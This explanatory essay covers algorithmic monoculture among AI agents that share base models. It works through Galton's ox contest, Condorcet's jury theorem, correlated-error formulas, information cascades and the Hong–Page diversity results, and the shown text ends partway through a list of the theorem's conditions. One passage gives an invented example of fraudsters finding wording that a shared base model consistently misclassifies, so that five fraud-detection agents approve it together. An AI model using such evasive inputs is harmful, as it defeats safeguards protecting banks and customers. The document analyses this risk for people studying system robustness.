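# Independence of judgment and algorithmic monoculture among AI agents

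## What independent judgment is and how shared models can remove it

A group of judges, human or machine, has independent judgment when one member's mistakes give no clue to another's. Such a group can be far more accurate than its members, because averaging the answers or counting the votes cancels mistakes in opposite directions. Without independence, even a very large group can do little better than one member. This now matters in practice for artificial intelligence because companies use a small number of shared models to build AI agents, systems in which a model chooses and carries out actions toward a goal. If the agents inherit the same mistakes, a thousand of them may judge no better than one.

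### The ox at Plymouth

The classic demonstration comes from a weight-guessing contest at a livestock show in Plymouth, England, which the statistician Galton (1907) described in *Vox Populi*. Visitors paid sixpence for a card and wrote on it what they thought a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The best guesses won prizes. Galton later borrowed the cards, discarded thirteen as defective or illegible, and kept 787.

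Galton summed up the crowd by its median, the middle guess when all the guesses are put in order of size, because he argued that a majority of voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low. He published a median of 1,207 lb against a true weight of 1,198 lb, an error of 9 lb or 0.8 per cent. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets and found that both numbers were off by 1 lb. The median was 1,208 lb and the true weight was 1,197 lb, so the error was 11 lb. The mean, which Galton reported only after a reader asked about it, was 1,197 lb, the same as the true weight to the nearest pound.

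The individual guesses were much worse. A quarter of the entrants guessed 1,162 lb or less, and a quarter guessed 1,236 lb or more. One in twenty guessed over 120 lb too low. One person guessed the exact weight, 352 guessed too low, and 434 guessed too high. The low guesses were fewer but missed by more, so the errors balanced out.

Galton attributed the balance of errors to the conditions of the contest. The fee deterred jokers, the prize encouraged people to try, and the judgments were "uninfluenced by oratory and the like". Each entrant filled in their own card, and entrants had different knowledge: some were expert butchers and farmers, while others probably relied on whatever information they had picked up. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that the great majority of entrants in such contests probably worked with cattle, so the crowd consisted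 of experts and wasn't a sample of the voting public. That may explain why the individual errors were modest, but not why they cancelled out, because experts who had all learned the same faulty rule of thumb would have erred in the same direction.

One contest can't establish that the guesses were independent, and luck must have played some part in the mean being right to the pound. But a shared estimate would have spoiled the result. Suppose a board beside the ox had shown a dealer's estimate of 1,300 lb, and every entrant had moved halfway toward it. The mean would have risen to nearly 1,250 lb, and having ten times as many entrants would not have corrected the error. The guesses would also have been closer together, making the crowd seem more certain even though its mean was less accurate.

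### Error, bias, independence and correlation

An error is the gap between an answer and the truth or, for a yes-or-no question, a wrong answer. Bias is the part of a judge's error that goes in the same direction each time, as when a kitchen scale always reads two ounces heavy. Averaging can cancel biases that differ from judge to judge, but it doesn't remove a bias that the whole group shares, however many judges join. The dealer's board would have given the crowd a shared bias.

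Two judges have independent errors when knowing that one is wrong doesn't help you predict whether the other is. Error correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how far their errors are from independent. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the judges always make the same errors.

Agreement alone is poor evidence of correlated errors, because good judges often agree just by being right. If two judges each answer 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, both are right on 64 per cent of the questions and both are wrong on 4 per cent, so they agree on 68 per cent. Only agreement above 68 per cent would suggest that their errors are correlated.

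*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that any claim that models agree "too much" depends on the baseline chosen for independence and on which models and questions are included. For example, some questions are hard for every judge, so judges can make the same mistake independently, just as two strangers shown the same blurred photograph are both likely to misread it. An analyst who treats all questions as equally hard will therefore attribute more of the agreement to similarities between the models than one who accounts for difficulty.

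### How one base model becomes thousands of agents

A base model is a large trained model that many products and agents are built on. Training the language models behind most current agents means adjusting a vast set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Training is expensive, but copying the trained model costs almost nothing. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers can spread the cost of training over millions of running copies.

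A company that wants an agent therefore seldom trains its own base model. It rents or downloads one and puts software around it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual parts: code that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, access to outside tools, some form of memory, and often further training for the job.

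Suppose two lenders build loan-approval agents on the same base model. One lender's prompt, the written instructions given to the model before each case, asks for caution, while the other's asks for growth. The second agent will approve more loans, but the same weights process every application. If the model misreads a certain kind of employment history, a prompt that favors growth may not correct the error. Temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness a language model uses when it picks its words, can also produce different results, even when one agent processes the same file twice. These differences are random variation around the same tendencies, so averaging over repeated runs removes the variation but not the tendencies.

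Tools and private data have a better chance of separating the two lenders. An agent that can look up an applicant's payment record no longer has to guess at it, and a lender with twenty years of its own customers' repayments has evidence that its rival lacks. The gain disappears if both lenders buy the same credit file, and either way, the model still has to interpret the data. Further training changes the model more deeply because it alters the weights. But both lenders start from the same weights, and training on a few thousand examples of good loan decisions may not change behavior the examples don't cover.

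So the builder can vary a great deal, but agents built on the same base model still share what it acquired in its original training, including the gaps in its knowledge and the inputs that reliably mislead it. How much of this remains in the finished agents' decisions has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from the architecture.

In 2025, Hammond and colleagues thought it likely that, if current trends continued, a small number of similar underlying models would power many AI agents, because only well-funded developers can pay for training at the frontier. They also noted that newer developers had recently produced competitive models at lower cost, and cheaper training could weaken their forecast. But more developers would not by themselves mean more independent judges. Base models from different companies often have similar architectures and methods of further training, as Reid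 and colleagues point out, and the models learn from overlapping text such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that behave almost alike. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, draw the analogy from farming, where one pathogen can destroy a whole crop of a single variety, and note that writers on computer security had long used the same analogy. The opposite is polyculture, in which decision-makers use algorithms that differ in their errors. Ten algorithms from ten vendors are therefore not a polyculture if they all fail on the same cases.

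### Where shared errors come from

Errors can coincide for reasons that have little to do with one another, and the remedies differ accordingly.

The judges may share components, and agents that do can fail together even if they never exchange messages. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), work that Bommasani and colleagues published in 2022 supports a "component sharing hypothesis" that wide use of one foundation model (another term for a base model), or of models trained on the same data, makes it more common for the same people to lose out everywhere.

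The judges may also work from the same information about the case. Two recruiters with nothing in common, or two algorithms with no shared code, will both overlook a talent that the résumé doesn't mention. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that people make correlated errors too, because they share a culture and have overlapping information. Hiring managers, for instance, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those who speak with a foreign accent. Replacing many managers with one algorithm therefore removes less independence than it would if the managers had been independent.

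Finally, the judges may copy one another. Reid and colleagues call this conformity bias and distinguish it from monoculture because it arises while agents interact, whereas monoculture is present as soon as someone specifies the system. For example, if one agent fluently states a wrong claim and a second accepts it, a third now sees two agents in favour. The group can end up firmly agreeing on something that no member was very confident of at the start. The same can happen in a vote if the voters can see each other's ballots.

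Distinguishing these causes matters because fixing one can leave the others in place. Secret ballots stop agents from copying each other but don't correct a flaw in a shared base model, and switching to a different base model doesn't help when a résumé omits the important fact. The causes also overlap, since agents that share a base model may find each other's mistakes especially plausible.

### Two kinds of harm

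What a shared error costs depends on what people do with the judgments.

People sometimes pool the judgments of several AI agents. A bank runs five agents over each transaction and approves it if they all agree that it is legitimate, or a doctor asks several models for a diagnosis and takes the majority answer. The purpose of using several agents is to have them catch each other's mistakes. If they all make the same mistakes, the pool is no better than a single agent, and it may be worse for the user because unanimity looks like strong evidence. Reid and colleagues give an invented example in which all five agents in a fraud-detection system are made by further training one base model. Fraudsters find a pattern of wording that the base model consistently misclassifies, all five agents approve it, and the system reports high confidence.

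In other settings, nobody pools the agents' judgments. Each agent acts for its own client, but their actions can still combine to move a market. If ten thousand investors' agents draw the same conclusion from the same news and sell in the same minute, the price drops much further than if opinion had been divided. This can happen without any agent making a mistake, since each sale might have been sensible had it been the only one.

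The actions may also affect the same person. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of creditworthy applicants. The chance that all ten refuse a given creditworthy applicant is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they share one algorithm. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so an audit of any single lender would not reveal the difference. This excess of identical results for the same person is called outcome homogenization. Its extreme form, in which every decision-maker in a market rejects the same person, is called systemic exclusion.

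The arithmetic holds for loans because a lender can approve everyone above a bar. Jobs work differently, as Hedden and Raghavan argue against critics of monoculture. If the number of vacancies is fixed, the same number of people go without a job whether or not firms share an algorithm, but sharing one changes who those people are. Even when firms share an algorithm, a candidate whom the first firm passes over can be the second firm's top choice, because the first firm has already hired the favourite. Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of pooled information more seriously than the exclusion of individuals, while Kleinberg and Raghavan treat both the applicant rejected everywhere and the average quality of decisions as real concerns.

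Similarity between agents can also be useful. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from one base model may be able to reason about one another more easily, which would help two delivery robots that meet in a narrow corridor decide which should give way.

The effective number of judges in a group of agents is the number of independent judges whose average would be just as precise. A short formula calculates it from the group's size and error correlation. A thousand agents count as a thousand judges if their errors are unrelated and as one if they always err together, and real populations fall somewhere in between. A hospital that buys five second opinions from five agents needs to know this number, but someone whose agent sorts their own mail can mostly ignore it. The ten lenders can ignore it too, since none of them asked for a second opinion, though the applicant bears the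 consequences of their shared errors.

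## Why majorities and averages need errors that are not shared

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out how much a group gains by voting when its members' errors are independent. Much of the later work on his theorem is about how much of that gain remains when the errors are correlated.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a group chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of them right. Group sizes are odd throughout, so no vote ends in a tie. Condorcet assumed that every member is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, and that the members' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares their votes to repeated tosses of a coin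 weighted toward the truth.

Take judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time. Three of them are all right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. For a group of n, the same sum runs over every possible majority:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of members who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of n. At p = 0.6 the result is about 0.75 for 11 members and 0.98 for 101.

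Larger groups do better because two added voters are more likely to correct a wrong majority than to overturn a right one. They can change the outcome only if the majority led by one vote and both of them vote against it. If the group starts as a single judge who is right 60 per cent of the time, and the new voters are equally accurate, the chance of correcting a wrong answer is 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.144 and the chance of overturning a right one is 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.096. The difference, 0.048, is the increase in accuracy from 0.600 with one judge to 0.648 with three. For a group of any size, the ratio of these two chances is p/(1 − p), where p is each voter's chance of being right. Here the ratio is 1.5 to 1, so each added pair helps.

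The majority approaches certainty because of the law of large numbers. As the group grows, the share of members who are right settles near p, which is above the half that a majority needs. Among 101 voters at 60 per cent, about 61 will be right, give or take 5, and the majority fails only if the number drops below 51. Among 1,001 voters, about 601 will be right, give or take 15, and the number almost never drops below 501. Even a tiny edge is enough if the group is large. If 10,001 voters are each right 51 per cent of the time, their majority is correct about 98 per cent of the time. The same arithmetic works against a group whose members are usually wrong. If 101 voters are each right 40 per cent of the time, their majority is correct only 2 per cent of the time.

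The assumption of equal accuracy matters too. If a judge who is right 90 per cent of the time is joined by two who are right 60 per cent of the time, and each has one vote, the majority is right only 79 per cent of the time. But independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. If 100 of the 101 voters copy the other one, who is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is also right 60 per cent of the time.

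### The error that averaging leaves behind

The accuracy lost to correlated errors is easiest to calculate for averages when judges are neither fully independent nor purely copying each other. Suppose N judges estimate some quantity, each judge's errors average out to zero over many questions, and their variance, the average of the squared error, is σ². Suppose also that every pair of judges has error correlation ρ.

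The error of the group's average is the sum of the N errors divided by N. Squaring that sum produces N squares, each worth σ² on average, and N(N − 1) products of two different judges' errors, each worth ρσ² on average. Dividing by N² gives

variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²]/N² = σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

Adding judges shrinks (1 − ρ)/N toward zero but does not change ρ, so the variance cannot fall below ρσ². When ρ is not negative, each judge's error can be treated as the sum of a private part with variance (1 − ρ)σ² and a part common to everyone with variance ρσ². Averaging cancels the private parts against each other but leaves the common part, because it is the same in every estimate.

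Suppose 787 people, as many as in Galton's contest, guess an animal's weight with a typical error of 50 lb each. If their errors are independent, the typical error of their average is 1.8 lb. If the correlation between their errors is 0.1, the typical error of the average is nearly 16 lb, and adding a million more guessers would reduce it by less than a quarter of a pound.

An average of M independent judges has variance σ²/M. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for M gives the effective number of judges, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). For positive ρ, this number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ as N grows.

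| Error correlation ρ | 10 judges | 100 judges | 1,000 judges | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) studies a decision-maker who consults several sources, concentrating on errors that follow a joint normal distribution. It finds that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low", and that the value of each further source can fall quickly. The table shows this decline. At a correlation of 0.3, the first ten judges are worth 2.7 independent ones, and the next 990 together add about 0.6.

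The formula assumes that each judge's errors average zero, so it leaves out bias. A bias b that all the judges share adds b² to the group's mean squared error, whatever the group's size. Whether a shared error counts as bias or as correlation depends on the range of questions. If a model overvalues every house in one town, all its copies are biased about that town. If it also undervalues houses in other towns by as much, its errors over the whole country may average zero, and the flaw then appears as a high correlation between the copies' errors. In both cases, adding copies doesn't reduce the error they share.

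### Judges that come in families

A single ρ for every pair is too simple for AI agents, since two agents on the same base model probably share more errors than two agents on different ones. Suppose N agents divide equally among k base models. Write ρw for the error correlation between two agents within a family, meaning on the same base model, and ρb for the correlation between agents from different families. Each agent then has N/k − 1 relatives and N − N/k strangers, and counting the products as before gives

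variance of the average = (σ²/N)[1 + (N/k − 1)ρw + (N − N/k)ρb]

For a large population, this approaches a floor of σ²[ρw/k + (1 − 1/k)ρb], so the effective number of judges cannot exceed 1 divided by the expression in brackets. A hypothetical example sets the correlation within a family at 0.8 and compares families whose errors are uncorrelated with families whose errors correlate at 0.3.

| Number of base models | Ceiling if ρb = 0 | Ceiling if ρb = 0.3 |
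| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 2.9 |
| Unlimited | none | 3.3 |

If the families are unrelated, every new base model adds the same amount. If they are related, the correlation between them soon limits the gain, so suppliers after the first few add little. How much a more competitive market for base models could improve pooled judgments therefore depends on ρb, which researchers have to measure for real language models.

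The formula also shows that extra copies add little. With a correlation of 0.3 between families, five agents, each on a different base model, are equivalent to 2.3 independent judges, and a thousand agents on the same five models are equivalent to only 2.5.

Unequal market shares lower the number further. Suppose one base model runs 70 per cent of the agents, two others run 10 per cent each, and another two run 5 per cent each. A simple average over all the agents is then worth about 1.8 judges, no more than if two base models had split the market equally. Whoever pools the answers can bring the number back to 2.5 by averaging the answers from each base model first and then averaging those results, but only if they know which agents run on which model.

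### Votes with a common cause

Votes can be correlated even in a secret ballot, where nobody can copy anyone else, because the same things can influence every voter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and conditions such as noise or heat that affect everyone's judgment. If one juror has erred, the evidence is more likely to have been misleading or the room too hot, so the other jurors are more likely to have erred too.

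Jury theorems for dependent votes differ in where they assume the dependence comes from. In 1989, Boland, Proschan and Tong modeled an opinion leader whom every other voter copies with some probability. If everyone is right 60 per cent of the time on their own, and each follower copies the leader 30 per cent of the time, then a follower is right with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72 when the leader is right and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 when the leader is wrong. In a large crowd, the majority will therefore almost certainly match the leader, so the crowd is about as accurate as the leader, although its members think for themselves most of the time.

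If followers copy the leader less than one time in six, more than half of them are right even when the leader is wrong, so the majority's chance of being right still approaches 100% as the group grows.

Ladha (1992) described dependence through the correlations between pairs of voters, which might arise because a few schools of thought dominate a debate. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) group his model with the opinion-leader models. They point out that in both, the probability that the majority is right still approaches certainty as the number of voters grows, provided the votes aren't too highly correlated, though dependence usually slows this convergence.

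The amount of correlation a majority can tolerate depends on how accurate the judges are. The share of right votes in a very large group averages p and has variance ρp(1 − p), by the same reasoning as for averages. Cantelli's inequality limits how often a quantity with a known mean and variance can fall a given distance below its mean. It guarantees that a very large majority beats one judge if the correlation is below about 0.14 when judges are 80 per cent accurate, or below about 0.03 when they are 60 per cent accurate. Weak judges are right only slightly more than half the time, so a small shared error can make the majority wrong.

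Above those levels, the pairwise correlation doesn't determine how accurate a majority will be. The followers in the opinion-leader example have an error correlation of only 0.09, and their majority's accuracy never exceeds 60 per cent. Judges who are right 84 per cent of the time on three questions out of eleven and 51 per cent of the time on the other eight have the same error correlation and the same overall accuracy of 60 per cent. Yet the majority of a large enough group of them is right on practically every question, because their accuracy is above one half on each one. Kaniovski (2008) proved a related result, that there is a family of distributions in which correlation has no effect on a jury's accuracy. The effective number of judges is therefore exact for averages but only a rough guide for majorities, whose accuracy depends on how often the common cause pushes most of the group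 to the wrong side.

Dietrich and List changed the limit that a majority's accuracy approaches as the jury grows. They observed that a larger jury doesn't usually bring more evidence, because jurors hear the same witnesses and see the same exhibits. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, a thousand jurors will see the same hair. In their model, the truth influences the evidence and only the evidence influences the votes, so the votes are independent once the evidence is fixed. They define a juror's competence as the probability of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would, and they assume it is above one half.

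Suppose the evidence points the right way in 90 per cent of trials and each juror independently reads it correctly 70 per cent of the time. One juror reaches the true verdict with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, since misreading misleading evidence also leads to the truth. Eleven jurors have a correct majority about 84 per cent of the time. As the jury grows, this approaches but never exceeds 90 per cent, the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. Voting can correct individual jurors' misreadings, but not misleading evidence that they all share.

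Dietrich and List prove that this can make it impossible to meet the criminal standard of proof. In this example, if guilt and innocence were equally likely before the trial, even a unanimous guilty verdict from an enormous jury would make guilt only 90 per cent probable. A court that required 95 per cent for proof beyond reasonable doubt could never convict, however many jurors agreed.

### When the majority does worse than one member

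*Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) extends the argument from shared evidence to every common cause. Sunny weather, for example, might make all the jurors more lenient, so even someone who knew whether the defendant was guilty could learn about one juror's vote from another's. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore define a decision problem as the fact in question together with all the circumstances that influence more than one opinion. The votes are independent given the problem if no opinion affects another and neither the opinions nor their private causes affect the fact.

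Adding more facts to the description of a problem makes it safer to assume that voters are independent, but less safe to assume that they are competent. Condorcet's theorem needs voters who are right more than half the time. This is plausible for competent people over problems in general, but much less plausible for each particular problem once the description includes everything that might mislead them. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a team of doctors who rely on a pregnancy test that has returned a rare false negative, so that almost all of them will be wrong.

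Their theorem allows for this by dividing problems into easy ones, on which each person has the same probability p, above one half, of being right, and hard ones, on which that probability is 1 − p. As the group grows, the accuracy of its majority approaches the proportion of easy problems. If 70 per cent of problems are easy and p is 0.8, one judge is right 62 per cent of the time and the majority of a very large group nearly 70 per cent. Larger groups do better as long as easy problems outnumber hard ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann defend that condition by noting that anyone who was wrong more often than right could improve by reversing every answer. To do this, people would have to find out how often they had been wrong.

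Dietrich and Spiekermann warn that without the symmetry between p and 1 − p, larger crowds can be less wise even if most problems are easy. If each judge's accuracy is 90 per cent on half of the problems and 30 per cent on the other half, each is right 60 per cent of the time overall, as in Condorcet's example. The votes on each problem are independent, so the formula for majorities applies to each half separately.

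| Voters | Right on easy half | Right on hard half | Right overall | If all errors were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 97% | 22% | 59% | 65% |
| 5 | 99% | 16% | 58% | 68% |
| 11 | 100% | 8% | 54% | 75% |
| 101 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 98% |

A majority exaggerates whatever tendency its members have. On the easy half, a single judge is already right 90 per cent of the time, so a majority can gain at most 10 percentage points. On the hard half, a single judge is right 30 per cent of the time by luck, but as the group grows the majority eventually never is, which loses all 30 points. Averaged over both halves, the large group is 10 points less accurate than any of its members, and its wrong answers still receive about 70 per cent of the vote.

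A person can ask one language model the same question a hundred times and take the most common answer. The runs are independent given the question, so voting helps when the model usually answers correctly. If the model usually gives the same wrong answer, voting discards the occasional correct answer.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010), in *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises*, prove a more general theorem in which large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem requires accuracy to exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. The worked example violates this condition because accuracy is 20 points below one half on half of the problems and never 20 points above it. Whether a real group of judges meets the condition depends on how its accuracy varies from problem to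 problem, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show.

### Errors that offset one another

Condorcet's result holds if competent voters judge independently, but it can also hold when they don't, as it did for the judges with accuracies of 84 and 51 per cent. Groups can do better than they would with independent errors if their errors are negatively correlated, so that one member's mistake makes another's less likely.

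Suppose three judges answer three questions and each is wrong on a different one. Each judge is right two times out of three, but the majority is right every time because the other two outvote the mistaken one. If the judges were equally accurate but their errors were independent, the majority would be right only 74 per cent of the time. Kaniovski proved, in one model of correlated votes among equally competent jurors, that negative correlation raises a jury's accuracy and positive correlation lowers it. With positive correlation, adding members can make the jury less accurate until it reaches a certain size, after which further members help.

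Judges' errors can be negatively correlated when the judges watch different parts of a situation. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe an intelligence agency that knows two suspects will meet if and only if both leave home at noon. One agent watches each house, and the two agents can't communicate. If each suspect leaves with probability one half, independently of the other, and each agent predicts a meeting when their own suspect leaves, each agent is right three times out of four. The agents are never wrong together, because an agent errs only when their own suspect leaves and the other stays, and the other agent then correctly predicts no meeting.

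Negatively correlated errors also help averages. If three judges have a pairwise error correlation of −0.25, the formula for the effective number gives 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6, so the three are as good as six independent judges. The correlation can't be as strongly negative in larger groups, because when two judges make opposite mistakes, a third can't make the opposite mistake to both. Since a variance can't be negative, the pairwise correlation among N judges can't be lower than −1/(N − 1), the level at which their errors cancel completely. Three judges can reach −0.5, as those in the voting example do, but a hundred can't go below about −0.01.

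### How rational copying destroys independence

Judges who have independent evidence can still lose the benefit of it if they decide one after another and see what earlier judges chose. In 1992 Banerjee, and separately Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, showed that this can happen even if everyone reasons correctly. In such an information cascade, judges follow earlier choices whatever their own evidence suggests.

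In the simplest version, two options are equally likely to be the better one. Each person receives a private signal that points to the better option 70 per cent of the time. The signals are independent, given which option is better. People choose in turn, and each sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them.

Ann goes first and follows her signal, her only information. Ben sees her choice and can infer her signal from it. If his own signal agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin.

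Cara comes next. If Ann and Ben chose differently, she knows that their signals conflicted and cancel out, so she is in the position Ann was in. If they chose alike, she knows that Ann's signal favored the choice and that Ben's probably did. Together these outweigh her own signal, so she follows them even if hers favors the other option. Dan can work out that Cara would have made that choice regardless of her signal, so he learns nothing new from it. He has the same evidence from Ann and Ben that she had, so he follows them too, as does everyone after him.

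The chance of a wrong cascade follows from Ann's and Ben's choices. Ann is wrong with probability 0.3. Ben then joins her if his signal is also wrong (probability 0.3), or if it is right but the coin toss goes against it (0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35). So they both choose the worse option with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. By the same reasoning, they both choose the better option with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. In the remaining 21 per cent of cases they differ, and the process starts again with Cara. The probability of a wrong cascade is therefore 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595), or about 25 per cent. If people with conflicting evidence trust their own signal instead of tossing a coin, the probability falls to about 16 per cent.

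Adding people to the sequence doesn't help, because a cascade has begun by the sixth person about 99 per cent of the time, and after that nobody's signal affects the outcome. A secret vote would have used all the signals. Eleven people voting secretly would choose the worse option only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a million people choosing publicly, one after another.

The cascade can form even if nobody is foolish or timid. Someone who joins it is right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for someone who relies on a private signal alone, so copying is better for that person. But it harms those who choose later, because a choice that ignores the chooser's own signal gives them no information.

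Banerjee used a story about two restaurants to show how much evidence can go unused. Everyone starts with a very slight leaning toward restaurant A. Of a hundred people, 99 have a signal that B is better, but the one person with a signal for A chooses first and goes to A. The next person's signal for B cancels what that choice revealed, so the slight leaning decides and this person also goes to A. Everyone else is in the same situation, so all hundred eat at A even though 99 of their signals favored B.

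Cascades are also fragile, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch emphasized, because a long line of identical choices rests on the evidence of the first few people. In the example with 70 per cent signals, one public report that contradicts the crowd and is right 80 per cent of the time is enough to make the next person act on a private signal again. An observer who treats a thousand identical choices as a thousand independent opinions would wrongly expect such a report to make no difference.

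The damage comes from passing on choices without the evidence for them. If each person also disclosed their signal, the hundredth would have a hundred independent signals and would hardly ever be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly concludes that when members share their sources in discussion before a vote, their votes become less independent, but each member has more evidence and will usually judge better. It also warns that discussion sometimes spreads misleading evidence or sets off a cascade of its own.

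## When a diverse group beats an able one

Anyone assembling a panel of judges may have to choose between the highest scorers and a more varied group with lower scores. Condorcet's theorem and the formula for averages don't settle the choice, because they assume that all the judges are equally accurate. The social scientist Scott Page has argued that the varied group can do better. He relies partly on an identity about averages, which is true but shows less than it seems to. He also relies on a theorem and a simulation about problem solving, both of which critics have attacked.

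### What the spread of the guesses contributes

Page presented the identity in his 2007 book *The Difference* as the diversity prediction theorem. Suppose several people guess a quantity whose true value is t, and their guesses average c. The error of any guess g splits into its distance from the average and the average's distance from the truth:

g − t = (g − c) + (c − t)

Squaring both sides gives (g − c)² + 2(g − c)(c − t) + (c − t)². When we average this over all the guesses, the middle term disappears, because the distances g − c add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

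squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the guesses

If three guesses are 10, 14 and 18 and the true value is 13, the average guess is 14 and its squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 9, 1 and 25, which average 11.67. The guesses' squared distances from 14 are 16, 0 and 16, which average 10.67. Subtracting 10.67 from 11.67 gives 1, the squared error of the average guess.

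Since a variance can't be negative, the squared error of the group's average guess is never larger than the average squared error of its members. But the group doesn't always beat its best member. In this example, the person who guessed 14 did exactly as well as the group.

Krogh and Vedelsby derived the same identity in 1995 for ensembles, in which a program combines the outputs of several models into one answer. You can compute the variance from the guesses alone, but you need the true answer to compute the average squared error. If five agents give nearly the same answer, the variance is close to zero whether they are all right or all wrong.

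Although the variance is subtracted, more diversity does not guarantee less group error, because changing the guesses usually changes the average squared error too. If the outer guesses move from 10 and 18 to 4 and 24, the variance rises from 10.67 to 66.67, the average squared error rises from 11.67 to 67.67, and the group's squared error is still 1. If only the highest guess moves, from 18 to 30, the variance rises to 74.67, but the group's squared error rises to 25. Guesses of 12, 13 and 14 have hardly any variance, but they average exactly 13, the true value, so the group's squared error is 0.

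The diversity prediction theorem is an identity, so it can't show that adding diversity helps, because new members may add more individual error than variance. Diversity clearly helps only when individual accuracy stays the same. In that case, if the judges are unbiased and equally accurate, a wider spread of judgments means that their errors are less correlated, which restates the earlier result about the variance of an average. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) also stresses the role of ability in the diversity prediction theorem.

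### Search rules on a circle

Averaging can combine numerical estimates, but not engine designs. Page, in *Making the Difference*, attributes the benefit of diversity in problem solving to superadditivity, meaning that tools used together can achieve more than the sum of what each achieves alone. For example, one person may be able to improve a solution that another is stuck on.

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, introduce the idea with a hiring decision. An organization tests 1,000 applicants, all of them capable, and can hire either the 20 top scorers or 20 applicants at random. They look for conditions under which the random 20 do better.

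In their simulation, the possible solutions are 2,000 points around a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver follows a search rule, which is an ordered list of three different numbers from 1 to 12. A solver with the rule (1, 4, 11) first checks the point one step clockwise and moves there if its value is higher. It then does the same for the point 4 steps ahead of its current position, then 11, then 1 again, and stops when none of the three checks finds a higher value. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 such rules, and a rule's score is the average value of its stopping points over all 2,000 starting points.

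The solvers in a group take turns. The first searches until it gets stuck, the second starts from that point, and so on around the group until nobody can improve the solution. The group can therefore get stuck only at a point where every member would get stuck.

In one typical run, the ten best solvers averaged 87.1 individually and ten random ones averaged 85.6. As groups, the best scored 93.2 and the random ones 94.7. Over 50 trials of each version, the random groups also scored higher.

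| Group size and longest step | Best solvers | Random solvers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 solvers, up to 12 steps | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 solvers, up to 12 steps | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 solvers, up to 20 steps | 93.52 | 96.08 |

According to Hong and Page, the best group loses because the rules that do best on a given circle are similar, so they tend to get stuck in the same places. They measure the diversity of two rules by the share of positions in which their numbers differ. In the first row of the table, diversity averaged 71 per cent among the best solvers and 91 per cent among the random ones. When the group size doubled, the best group had to include more varied rules, and it trailed the random group by half as much.

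However, ability could make little difference in the simulation. In the same typical run, the best rule scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3, so choosing the best solvers raised the average member's score by only a point and a half. Working as a group raised the score by six to nine points. *The Diversity-Ability Trade-Off in Scientific Problem Solving* (2022) similarly argues that the model's problem-solving task is too impoverished for studying how diversity trades off against ability.

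### The theorem and its proof

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the logic of the simulation. It concerns a finite set of solutions, one of which is best, and a pool of solvers that meets these conditions:

- A solver never finishes at a worse solution than it started from, and searching again from its stopping point gets it no further.
- The problem is difficult: no solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
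- The pool is diverse: at every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool can move on.
- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.

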